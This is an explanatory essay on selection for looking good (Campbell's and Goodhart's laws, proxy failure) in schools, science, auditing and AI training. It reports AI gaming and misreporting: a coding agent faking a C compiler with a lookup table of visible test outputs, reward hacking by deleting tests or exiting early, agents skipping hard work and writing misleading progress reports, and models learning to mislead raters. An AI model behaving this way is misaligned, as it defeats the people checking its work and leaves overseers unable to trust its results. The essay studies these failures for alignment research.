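# Selection for looking good without anyone scheming: schools, science, auditing and AI training

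## The shared pattern and its terms

Selection for looking good happens when work, methods or behaviour spread because people judge them to be good, whether or not they are. Social scientists have described it in schools, police forces, laboratories and central banks since at least the 1970s. AI safety researchers study it because companies train AI systems in a similar way. The system produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

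Mathematics scores in Chicago's public schools rose by 0.30 standard deviations, or 12 percentile points, between 1993 and 2000. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, an article from ASCD, an American association of educators, cites Chicago as an example of gains on a high-stakes test that did not appear on lower-stakes tests. In psychology, researchers using the standard methods of their field reported that university students could foresee the output of a random number generator. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) lists that result among the false discoveries of well-intentioned scientists. The energy company Enron paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. Andersen approved Enron's accounts for that year, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that an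 AI coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises programs with little supervision, built a database that passed every test the agent could see but only 35% of the hidden tests. The hidden tests only combined features that the visible tests had checked one at a time. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and that code failed when a query needed several at once.

In each case someone wants a thing that is hard to see (learning, a true finding, sound accounts, a working program) and rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The proxy then improves more than the thing does. Enron fits the pattern only partly, because its executives lied on purpose. The part that fits is that the auditor signed off on the accounts of a client who was paying for the opinion. The real thing doesn't have to get worse, and Chicago's pupils may well have learned some extra mathematics.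 Zhao and colleagues measure the gap for software by subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible one, which gives 65 percentage points for the database and would give zero for a program that met its specification. Approval optimization is the general name for any process that favours work because someone judges it good.

### Campbell, Goodhart and the slogan

Most writing on this subject draws on two statements from the 1970s. One is by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1976 that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The rest of the sentence, quoted at the head of Smaldino and McElreath's paper, adds that the indicator will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore predicts damage to both the indicator and the process it measures. Campbell's example of police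 clearance rates (the share of crimes that the police solve) shows both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could leave complaints unrecorded, which makes the figure misleading. They could also undermine justice by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessions to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar may not have committed.

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. That year the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."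 In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Steele explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) that the law concerns relationships that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when economists collected the data.

The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is neither Campbell's nor Goodhart's. The glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations in 1997. It is catchier than the originals but less accurate. In 1975 the money supply was still a good measure of money, but it no longer predicted income. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* similarly objects that a vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases does not thereby make the number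 of cases a bad measure of smallpox. A reader replied that officials count only detected cases and can lower that figure by testing less. That is fair, but it supports Goodhart's wording, because what breaks down is the statistical regularity linking detected cases to actual ones. Likewise, a coding agent's pass rate remains an exact count of the tests passed, but one can no longer infer from it that the code works.

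The slogan also leaves out Campbell's points that corruption increases the more a measure is used, and that this use damages the process being measured. Goodhart's later account adds a complication that is rarely quoted. An authority that has set a target wants to see it met, and may overlook manipulation so that it can claim success.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguishes Campbell's work on how people exploit a metric from Goodhart's observation that an inference about a system fails when the rules change. Later writers have applied both laws much more broadly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, identify several distinct failures under the one name, so citing "Goodhart's law" does not explain how a particular proxy diverged from its goal.

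### Routes that need no plot

Of the ways this pattern can arise, selection requires the fewest assumptions about people's psychology. The simplest form of selection is filtering. Colleges that admit students on high-school grades will take in some who chose easy classes and cared more about grades than about learning. Manheim points out that this can happen even if no student changes anything in response to the admissions rule. The effects of filtering accumulate when those who are selected pass on their habits. Smaldino and McElreath borrow Darwin's conditions for natural selection, which are that practices vary, the variation affects who succeeds, and successors inherit the practices. Laboratories meet all three conditions. Some use methods that yield publishable results faster, publications help researchers get jobs, and graduate students carry their supervisors' methods into laboratories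 of their own. A field can therefore drift towards methods that produce false positives without any scientist deciding to lower a standard.

Incentive response means that a person or system changes its behavior because it expects a reward. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Students will then probably ask a great many questions, some of which get in the way of learning. In practice, incentive response is hard to distinguish from selection because both produce the same bad questions or weak studies, but the two should differ in timing. If a university stopped rewarding the number of publications, researchers who were responding to the reward would have reason to slow down at once, whereas habits that had spread by selection would persist until other habits outcompeted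 them. Smaldino and McElreath think that science contains a mixture of the two, but concede that there is too little evidence to estimate the proportions.

In motivated reasoning, a person sincerely reaches a conclusion that they have reason to want. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may look at a doubtful estimate and sincerely find it reasonable, so being honest does not prevent the problem. The term is harder to apply to AI. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (April 2026), reports AI agents that stopped work early, gave poor excuses for it, and wrote progress reports that misled other AI systems working on the same project. Greenblatt calls some of this motivated reasoning but finds it hard to tell whether the systems believe their excuses. When applied to a language model, the term describes how the text reads and leaves open whether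 there is a belief behind it.

Deliberate cheating falls outside these routes because the cheat knows that the impression is false, but it can still contribute to them. To show how easily scholars could inflate the h-index, a count of well-cited papers, one group of researchers wrote six fake papers that heavily cited the group's own work and posted them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the group's scores jumped. Smaldino and McElreath note that cheaters may invent such a trick, which may then spread because of its results. People who adopt it later may consider it normal practice.

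*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts an AI agent as scheming if it "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". By this definition, an agent can misbehave occasionally, for example by reward hacking (getting a high score by a route its designers did not want), without scheming. Other writers use the word more narrowly, for an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The broader definition is more useful for comparing AI with people, because auditors and scientists can have hidden objectives but don't go through training runs.

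One episode from Zhao and colleagues shows how these categories can overlap. They asked a coding agent for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. The agent produced a real one, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a fake by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler, storing the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and writing a program that looked up the right output for each test. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues class the table as a deliberate exploit. But the agent was working inside a separate search program, which involved no deceit and selected the fake because its visible score was higher.

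### How a language model gets its habits

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In the first stage of training, usually called pre-training, software runs through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. This makes the model good at imitating text. Nobody scores its answers at this stage, but the text it learns from includes many examples of people overselling their work.

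Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that received a high score. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same task, each answer gets a score, and an update makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. The further an answer's score is from the average, the larger the change, regardless of why the answer got that score.

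People can read and score the answers themselves, but this is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of human comparisons ("answer A is better than answer B") and train a second network, the reward model, to imitate them. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training fits these numbers so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of raters should prefer A. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody reads. It misses what its raters tended to miss and makes mistakes of its own, so its scores are a proxy for the raters' judgments, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answers.

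Developers can do without human opinion where a computer can check the result. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how this usually works for programming. The model receives a copy of a real software project from just before someone fixed a known fault, and a description of the fault. Hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, then decide the reward. This method works at great scale and catches a lot of bad code. But a model can also earn full reward by deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or exiting early with a signal that reports success. Sometimes the people who prepare the project forget to remove its later history, so the model can find the official repair there. Gui observes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real solution.

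This procedure fits Darwin's conditions fairly well. The model's answers vary, the scores have consequences, and the updated parameters preserve the tendencies that scored well. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses the same vocabulary to discuss what each stage of training might "select for". Its author had earlier estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10% for pre-training alone and 20 to 25% for reinforcement learning on long tasks with effects in the world. Those are one person's guesses, but the higher estimate is for the stage that uses scores.

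### Between honest error and scheming

A worker who makes honest mistakes isn't trying to get them past reviewers, but the mistakes left after review can still be mostly ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a worker makes ten errors that reviewers nearly always notice and ten that they nearly always miss, and reviewers catch nine of the first ten and one of the second. The work has improved, because only half the errors remain. But nine of the remaining ten are hard for reviewers to notice, so a second review of the same kind will find few of them. If training then rewards whatever passed, the model learns to avoid the visible errors but not the others. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen in AI-written research, with approval optimization concentrating the errors among those "that human reviewers are least likely to catch". The problem is worst on hard-to-check tasks, where the evaluator's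 judgement is an unreliable guide to whether the work is right.

Output shaped to look good can resemble sabotage even when nobody intends any, because a schemer would also leave errors where nobody looks. Greenblatt reports behaviour between scheming and honest error in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which the company has since superseded, and attributes it to "apparent-success-seeking". The agents skipped the tricky parts of large tasks, particularly where an omission would not be obvious, and then presented a long list of everything they had done. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. An agent guarding a hidden objective would have had strong reason to keep up the pretence. Honest error doesn't explain the behaviour any better, because careless omissions would not be concentrated where they are hardest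 to see.

People disagree about whether the human cases are a good guide to AI. One view is that a single mechanism, which its proponents call proxy failure, produces both the human and the AI cases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that, for AI-written safety research, the human cases make AI look safer than it is, because training pushes harder towards approval than ordinary research does and leaves errors that are harder to find. A third view is that the human cases make AI look harder to correct than it is, because developers can rerun, test and retrain a model in ways that aren't possible with a profession.

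## The case that one mechanism explains all

Some researchers argue that the same mechanism operates in schools, laboratories and AI training, which is a stronger claim than that they resemble one another. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that whenever a system rewards or selects things by an imperfect proxy, it comes under pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They call this proxy failure and find it in colonial administration, brain chemistry, corporate bonuses and pregnancy. If they are right, the troubles of exams and bonus schemes are direct evidence about AI training, because the same mechanism is at work in all of them.

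### Regulator, agent, proxy and goal

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began paying for dead rats. The corpses piled up, so the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Residents brought in thousands. People then noticed rats without tails running through the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents farmed rats for the reward. When the payments stopped, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

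John and colleagues describe cases like this with four terms. The regulator (here the colonial government) has a goal (fewer rats) that it cannot observe well, so it gives feedback on a proxy (tails). The agents are whatever the feedback acts on, in Hanoi the people delivering the tails. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be people. A regulator only has to behave as if it had a goal, and an agent only has to be able to produce the proxy in more than one way. John and colleagues assign these roles in some other cases as follows.

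| Case | Goal | Proxy | Regulator | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Knowledge and skills | Test scores, grades | Governments, funders | Teachers, schools |
| Science | Good research | Publication metrics | Funders, universities | Researchers, laboratories |
| Mate choice | A fit mate | A display, such as a peacock's tail | The choosing sex | The displaying sex |
| Addiction | Learning | Bursts of dopamine | The organism | Plans and habits represented in the brain |
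| AI optimization | Success by ethical means | The objective function | The AI architecture | Possible strategies |

In the last row, the agents are the possible strategies, not the AI system itself. For a language model, the regulator would be the scoring and updating procedure, and the agents would be the model's ways of answering. A way of answering can't intend anything, so the account applies whether or not a model wants approval. John and colleagues leave a full treatment of AI to others, so the details of this mapping go beyond their work.

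Regulators rely on proxies because they rarely have an alternative. Nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats, and no official could have foreseen everything residents might do to collect a one-cent bounty. A regulator that has to choose between options must rank them, and ranking them consistently places them on a single scale, however much information goes into the ranking. A reward model's scores for answers form such a scale.

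The pressure arises when feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. A teacher, for example, can spend an hour on a discussion that helps pupils but isn't measured by the test, on fractions, which help with both learning and scores, or on the format of the test questions, which helps mainly with scores. A government that rewards scores hopes for more teaching of fractions, but it may also get more drilling in question formats and fewer discussions. John and colleagues suggest that actions serving only the proxy often take fewer resources, and that more complex systems are more likely to allow them. They call the second claim a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

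This pressure doesn't always distort a measure. Some signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they indicate. A company whose internal targets drift too far from profit loses money, which gives its managers a reason to fix the targets. Soviet planners lacked that check. In a story that John and colleagues label apocryphal, a committee rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got millions of flimsy ones, then rewarded it for their weight and got a single immense nail. Economists' models of pay support a more modest remedy, which is to attach weaker rewards to measures that are easier to distort. John and colleagues think this explains why so many firms pay fixed wages.

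Regulators can also change the proxy or demand more of it, and then the agents adapt again. Mothers' bodies originally used luteinizing hormone early in pregnancy as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more of the signal and embryos to produce more, until primate embryos were making enormous quantities. John and colleagues call such a cycle a proxy treadmill, and they see it in grade inflation and the growing number of research metrics. Developers who patch a test after a coding agent exploits it may be in the same cycle.

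### What the commentators dispute

The journal printed the article with commentaries from other researchers, several of whom accept the pattern but dispute how widely it applies. Jakob Kapeller and colleagues object that many proxies are bad from the start, without any feedback loop driving them away from the goal. Profit is supposed to show how well a firm performs, but scientific publishers earn margins of 20 to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them unpaid. Universities count a scientist's public appearances as a sign of benefit to society, yet eugenicists had huge audiences in the 1920s. In AI training, likewise, a rater who cannot follow a proof judges proofs poorly from the start, before the model has adapted to anything. To show that training caused a gap between approval and quality, one has to show that the gap grew during training.

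Whether something has failed also depends on whose goal is considered. Tuomas Pernu notes that addiction is a failure for the person, while the person's dopamine system is working as it should. Peter Nonacs uses this point to dispute one of the article's own examples. A peahen that prefers extravagant tails may have less healthy sons, which looks like proxy failure if her goal is healthy offspring. But if her goal is grandchildren, the tail is an accurate guide, because sons with large tails attract more mates. John and colleagues accept that any claim of proxy failure presupposes a particular goal. This creates a practical difficulty with AI, because a company may want its chatbot both to give correct answers and to bring customers back, and flattery can defeat the first aim while serving the second.

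Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers describe a failure that they think the account doesn't cover. A parent tells a child who is watching videos to put the tablet down, and the child lays it on the table and keeps watching. The request is clear, and the child misunderstands it on purpose. With machines, they argue, engineers often don't realise they have specified something other than what they meant, and most machines don't try to work out the intention. That was a fair description of older systems. Current language models can usually infer what a user wants, and the agents that told Greenblatt at once that they hadn't finished the job had evidently understood the request. Understanding it doesn't remove the pressure, though, because the training update still depends on the score.

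The word "selection" is also disputed. Jonathan Bartlett points out that a person selects an action because of where it will lead, whereas natural selection only eliminates what fails now. John and colleagues treat the two as analogous because in both cases consequences determine what becomes more common. That is enough for a general description, but it leaves out that a planner can work out an exploit that has never occurred, while a process without foresight can only pick up exploits that happen to occur among the variants. Language-model training combines the two, since updates without foresight act on a model that can plan how to complete a task.

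Manheim and Garrabrant list four different failures under the name of Goodhart's law, which seems to be a further problem for a single mechanism. In their "regressional" case, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. In the "extremal" case, optimization reaches a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the "causal" case, an action that raises the proxy breaks its link with the goal, and in the "adversarial" case, other people break the link because they know about the proxy. John and colleagues reply in an appendix that regressional and extremal errors start as mistakes of inference but have real effects once somebody acts on them, and that the causal and adversarial cases differ only in how the optimization happens. This brings all four under one description, but the remedies still differ. Someone who knows how noisy a rating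 is can discount it, but a discount worked out in advance gives little protection against people who respond by inflating their ratings.

Bruce Burns raises the objection with the largest consequences for AI. He observes that mental shortcuts are proxies too. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and doctors can choose a treatment for heart-attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. These shortcuts are sometimes wrong, but they don't get worse with use. Burns suggests that this is because the doctor and the hospital want roughly the same thing, whereas Hanoi's residents wanted an income and the officials wanted fewer rats. If he is right, the problem is conflicting goals, and the solution is to align them rather than look for a better proxy. Honest scientists and AI systems with good intentions would then be fairly safe.

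John and colleagues cannot settle this with a theorem. They acknowledge that existing formal models are field-specific and that it is unclear what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. But simple arithmetic shows how far selection can go when no goals conflict.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose a rater scores 100 outputs, such as essays or computer programs, and keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the sum of the output's quality and its surface appeal, which are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The outputs have no goals and don't respond to the rater.

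The standard deviation of the ratings is then √2, or about 1.41 units. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning rating is on average 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 units above the mean. Because quality and appeal vary equally, each accounts for half of that excess, or about 1.8 units. A rater who attributed the whole excess to quality would overestimate the winner's quality advantage by a factor of two. If appeal had twice the standard deviation of quality, it would account for four-fifths of the excess, because the shares are proportional to the squares of the standard deviations.

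The winner is still 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical output, compared with 2.5 if the rater could see quality directly. The best-rated of 10,000 would be 2.7 standard deviations better. As long as appeal is independent of quality, higher quality can only improve an output's chance of winning, so on average the winner cannot be worse than an output picked at random. The rating is misleading at the top, where half of the apparent excellence is polish, but the rater still does much better using it than ignoring it.

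In drug discovery, the candidates are molecules, which have no goals. Arash Sadri and Sepideh Paknezhad write that for about four decades researchers have mostly chosen molecules by how tightly they bind to a target protein. Only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs originated from this approach. They count this as proxy failure. The percentage is good evidence that binding is a weak proxy, but it doesn't show that selecting for binding made the proxy any weaker, so Kapeller's objection applies.

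Selection can push quality below average only if raising appeal lowers quality. Suppose each output takes ten hours, an hour of checking adds one point of quality, and an hour of polishing adds two points of appeal. The highest rating then goes to work that nobody has checked. Economists use a similar trade-off to model teachers who divide their time between tested and untested work. Under these conditions, stricter selection by rating makes the work worse, even if the workers never learn how the rater decides.

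### Honest laboratories and false findings

Smaldino and McElreath built a model of science that contains a trade-off of this kind and no dishonesty. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is the probability that its methods detect an effect that really exists. It also has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false alarms. When a laboratory tests a false hypothesis, it gets a positive result anyway with probability

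α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Greater effort lowers this false-positive rate. Greater power raises it, because a laboratory that is readier to see effects also sees more that aren't there. (A laboratory that declared every hypothesis true would never miss a true one.) But effort takes time. In each period a laboratory begins a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

Journals in the model publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

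If the power is 0.8 and one new hypothesis in ten is true, an effort of 75 gives a false-positive rate of 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05. Of every 1,000 studies, 100 test true hypotheses and produce 80 positive results, while 900 test false hypotheses and produce 45. That makes 125 publishable findings, of which 36% are false. If effort drops to 10, the false-positive rate rises to 0.27. The same 1,000 studies then produce 80 true findings and 240 false ones, so 75% of the findings are false. The lower effort also lets the laboratory begin more studies.

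| | Effort 75 | Effort 10 | Effort 1 (the minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 27% | 67% |
| Studies begun per period | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Positive results per period | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| of which true | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| False share of positive results | 36% | 75% | 88% |

Cutting effort from 75 to 10 more than triples a laboratory's publications. The laboratory runs only 28% more studies, so most of the gain comes from a larger share of studies turning out positive. All of the increase in that share comes from false findings.

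The careless laboratory also makes slightly more true discoveries per period. A funder who wanted as many true findings as possible, and could recognise them, would prefer it. Readers can't recognise them, and the chance that a published finding is true has fallen from nearly two in three to one in four. So here, too, whether the proxy has failed depends on whose goal one takes. The extra true discoveries are also partly due to a simplification. Smaldino and McElreath keep statistical power fixed while effort falls, but a real laboratory that saved effort by using smaller samples would usually miss more true effects.

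To see how selection acts on this trade-off, Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories over a million periods and averaged 50 runs for each setting. In every period, an older laboratory closes and a new one opens. The new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten randomly drawn laboratories, with occasional small random changes. When they held effort constant and let power change, power rose until every study gave a positive result, which they consider unrealistic because no laboratory could get away with it. When they fixed power at its high starting level and let effort change, effort fell and the share of false findings rose, because laboratories that happened to take less care published more and so were copied more often.

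The simulations tested the obvious remedy, replication, which means repeating a published study to see whether the result holds. The conditions were favorable. Journals accepted all replications, and each earned half the credit of a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Smaldino and McElreath began with replications at 1% of all studies and let that rate evolve. It rose slowly to about 8%, while effort fell much faster. They then fixed the rate at higher levels. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

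They found the reason with a simpler version of the model, in which nothing evolved and each laboratory had an effort of either 75 (careful) or 15 (careless). With enough replication, the careful laboratories could do better on average, but some careless ones escaped exposure by luck and had the highest totals. In the full model, new laboratories copy the top performer in a sample, so these lucky, careless laboratories had the most successors. This rewards luck along with merit, just as picking the best-rated output rewards appeal along with quality.

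This part of the result may transfer poorly to AI. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens every above-average answer, not just the best one, so a habit's average reward matters more than its reward in the luckiest instance. Heavy penalties combined with frequent checks could work better in AI training than they did in the simulated laboratories.

Smaldino and McElreath use the model to test whether their argument is logically sound, and they did not run a full sensitivity analysis. They expect the conclusion to hold if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up output. They also say that plenty of good science survives, because hiring committees often look at more than the number of papers. Empirical evidence, rather than simulation, is needed to show how closely real laboratories follow the model and how much p-hacking (trying several analyses and reporting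 one that gives a significant result) adds to the problem.

The model does contain an answer to Burns. Its laboratories never cheat, but false findings still accumulate because a laboratory's intentions don't affect whether its methods spread. The same would be true of an AI system with good intentions if training rewarded its output for looking right. Good intentions would help only if they changed the output in ways that affected the score, or if they survived training that neither rewarded nor penalized them.

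### Machine learning and what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning will strengthen institutions' existing bias towards goals they can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error cannot help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. That requires understanding why a given kind of help would lead to a good decision. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live good lives. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the difference because it can search through far more strategies than people could try.

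In the best-of-a-hundred example, a wider search improved quality along with appeal, so more search alone does no harm. It can do harm when some outputs contain a trick that raises their rating without improving their quality. Suppose one output in a hundred contains such a trick, and it adds ten units to the rating. A search through ten outputs usually misses the trick, and its winner is on average about 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical output. A search through a hundred finds the trick almost two times in three, and its winner is on average only about 0.8 better. The wider search gives a worse result, although the rater and the outputs are the same. The fake C compiler in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was a trick of this sort.

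Christiano expects the effects to spread through society gradually. Companies would increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. For a while people would notice such problems and respond with better proxies and specific prohibitions. But as the system became more complex, making those repairs would itself require trial and error, and so would depend on another proxy. Meanwhile many people would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

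No AI system has to plan against anyone in this half of the essay; the other half is about systems that seek influence. Christiano compares the early stages to corporate lobbying and to the ordinary difficulty of getting employees to serve their employer's interests, as one would expect if a single mechanism were at work throughout. But the essay is a forecast based on reasoning, not data, and it assumes that people's ability to check results will improve more slowly than machines' ability to search. Machine learning can also make checking easier, for instance by writing hidden tests or finding the output that contains the trick. If the rater in the example could recognise the trick and reject every output that used it, a wider search would again produce better work.

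## The case that AI is worse than the human examples

Even if the same mechanism operates in schools, laboratories and AI training, it may do more damage in some than in others. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors will be harder to catch in safety research written by AI than in safety research written by humans. They examine a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe, in which AI agents do much of the research. Each generation of agents would study the next and help produce a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming. If the risk looked low enough, the developer would deploy that generation, which would then help assess its successor.

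Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They worry about research that looks convincing but is wrong, and set aside research that finds no solution, because the developer would know it had failed. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they test honesty in staged situations or experiment on weaker models, and must then judge what the results imply. People also make such judgements badly, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI would make the errors harder to spot. They support these reasons mostly with argument, though other researchers have measured some of the differences.

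### Training for approval, and unfamiliar mistakes

A scientist might receive a few hundred judgements from reviewers and employers over a career, while a model in training can receive millions of scores, each of which can adjust its behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect approval to shape AI-written research more than it shapes human research, and they expect the surviving errors to be concentrated where reviewers don't look.

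The best-known experiment on this point is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, with rewards that imitated human judgement. People given three to ten minutes per item approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The trained models' programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

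Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original paper's code. It cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that such training can improve work when the scorer has enough information to recognise a right answer. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks where the scorer lacks that information, and for those tasks the effect is still supported mainly by argument.

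Their second reason is that AI agents may make mistakes no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. A human researcher probably wouldn't choose that name, so a reviewer probably wouldn't look for the problem.

There is evidence that AI mistakes differ in kind from human ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the papers' official reviewers and some by three AI models. The AI reviews had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviews did not share, most often ignorance of what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for omitting details that physicists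 at CERN routinely keep in-house. The scientists noticed these mistakes, so unfamiliar mistakes are not necessarily hidden, though the study could not count any that the scientists missed. GPT-5.2's criticisms were also more often correct, significant and well supported than those of the best human reviewer (60% against 48%).

### Ten studies and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they all fail. AI agents are especially likely to share such errors when they are copies of one model.

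Suppose a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten studies all report that it is safe. Each study has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, whether or not the system is safe. The assurance the ten studies give together depends on how their errors are related.

| Relation between the errors | Chance that all ten call a dangerous system safe | Chance that the system is dangerous, given ten reports of "safe" |
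|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in a million |
| Probably independent, but with a 10% chance that all ten depend on one assumption | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 10 |
| All ten depend on one assumption | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

The first figure is 0.2 to the tenth power. In the middle row, the assumption is wrong one time in five, so the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.2. A modest doubt about independence removes nearly all the assurance. Checking each study's error rate would not reveal the problem, because in every row an average of two studies in ten are wrong.

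Shared errors do harm here because each study is a backup for the others. If the safety case instead needed all ten studies to be right, its chance of success would be only 11% with independent errors and 80% with fully shared errors.

Correlation between errors is the best measured of the five differences, although it has been measured on simpler tasks than research. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02%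 for independent judges. Simulated human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but that comparison favours people because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and drew the panels from the same pool.

The gap is larger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Combining models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and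 it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors.

A second AI opinion can still be useful. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Pooling works well for this task because only one system needs to flag an error for it to be caught. Pooling also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

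### More research than people can check

AI agents can already write faster than people can review. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), researchers set groups of agents to work on subjects ranging from a single topic to an entire field. After a few weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts, proofs and pieces of code that the researchers expected to need months to review them. The same paper cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

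Having more studies also makes shared errors more misleading. In the middle row of the table, the chance that the system is dangerous would be 5% after five unanimous studies, 10% after ten, and 20% after a hundred. An assessor who only counted papers would grow more confident as the risk rose. The risk rises because a hundred independent studies, each wrong one time in five, would almost never all agree, so their agreement is strong evidence that they depend on one assumption.

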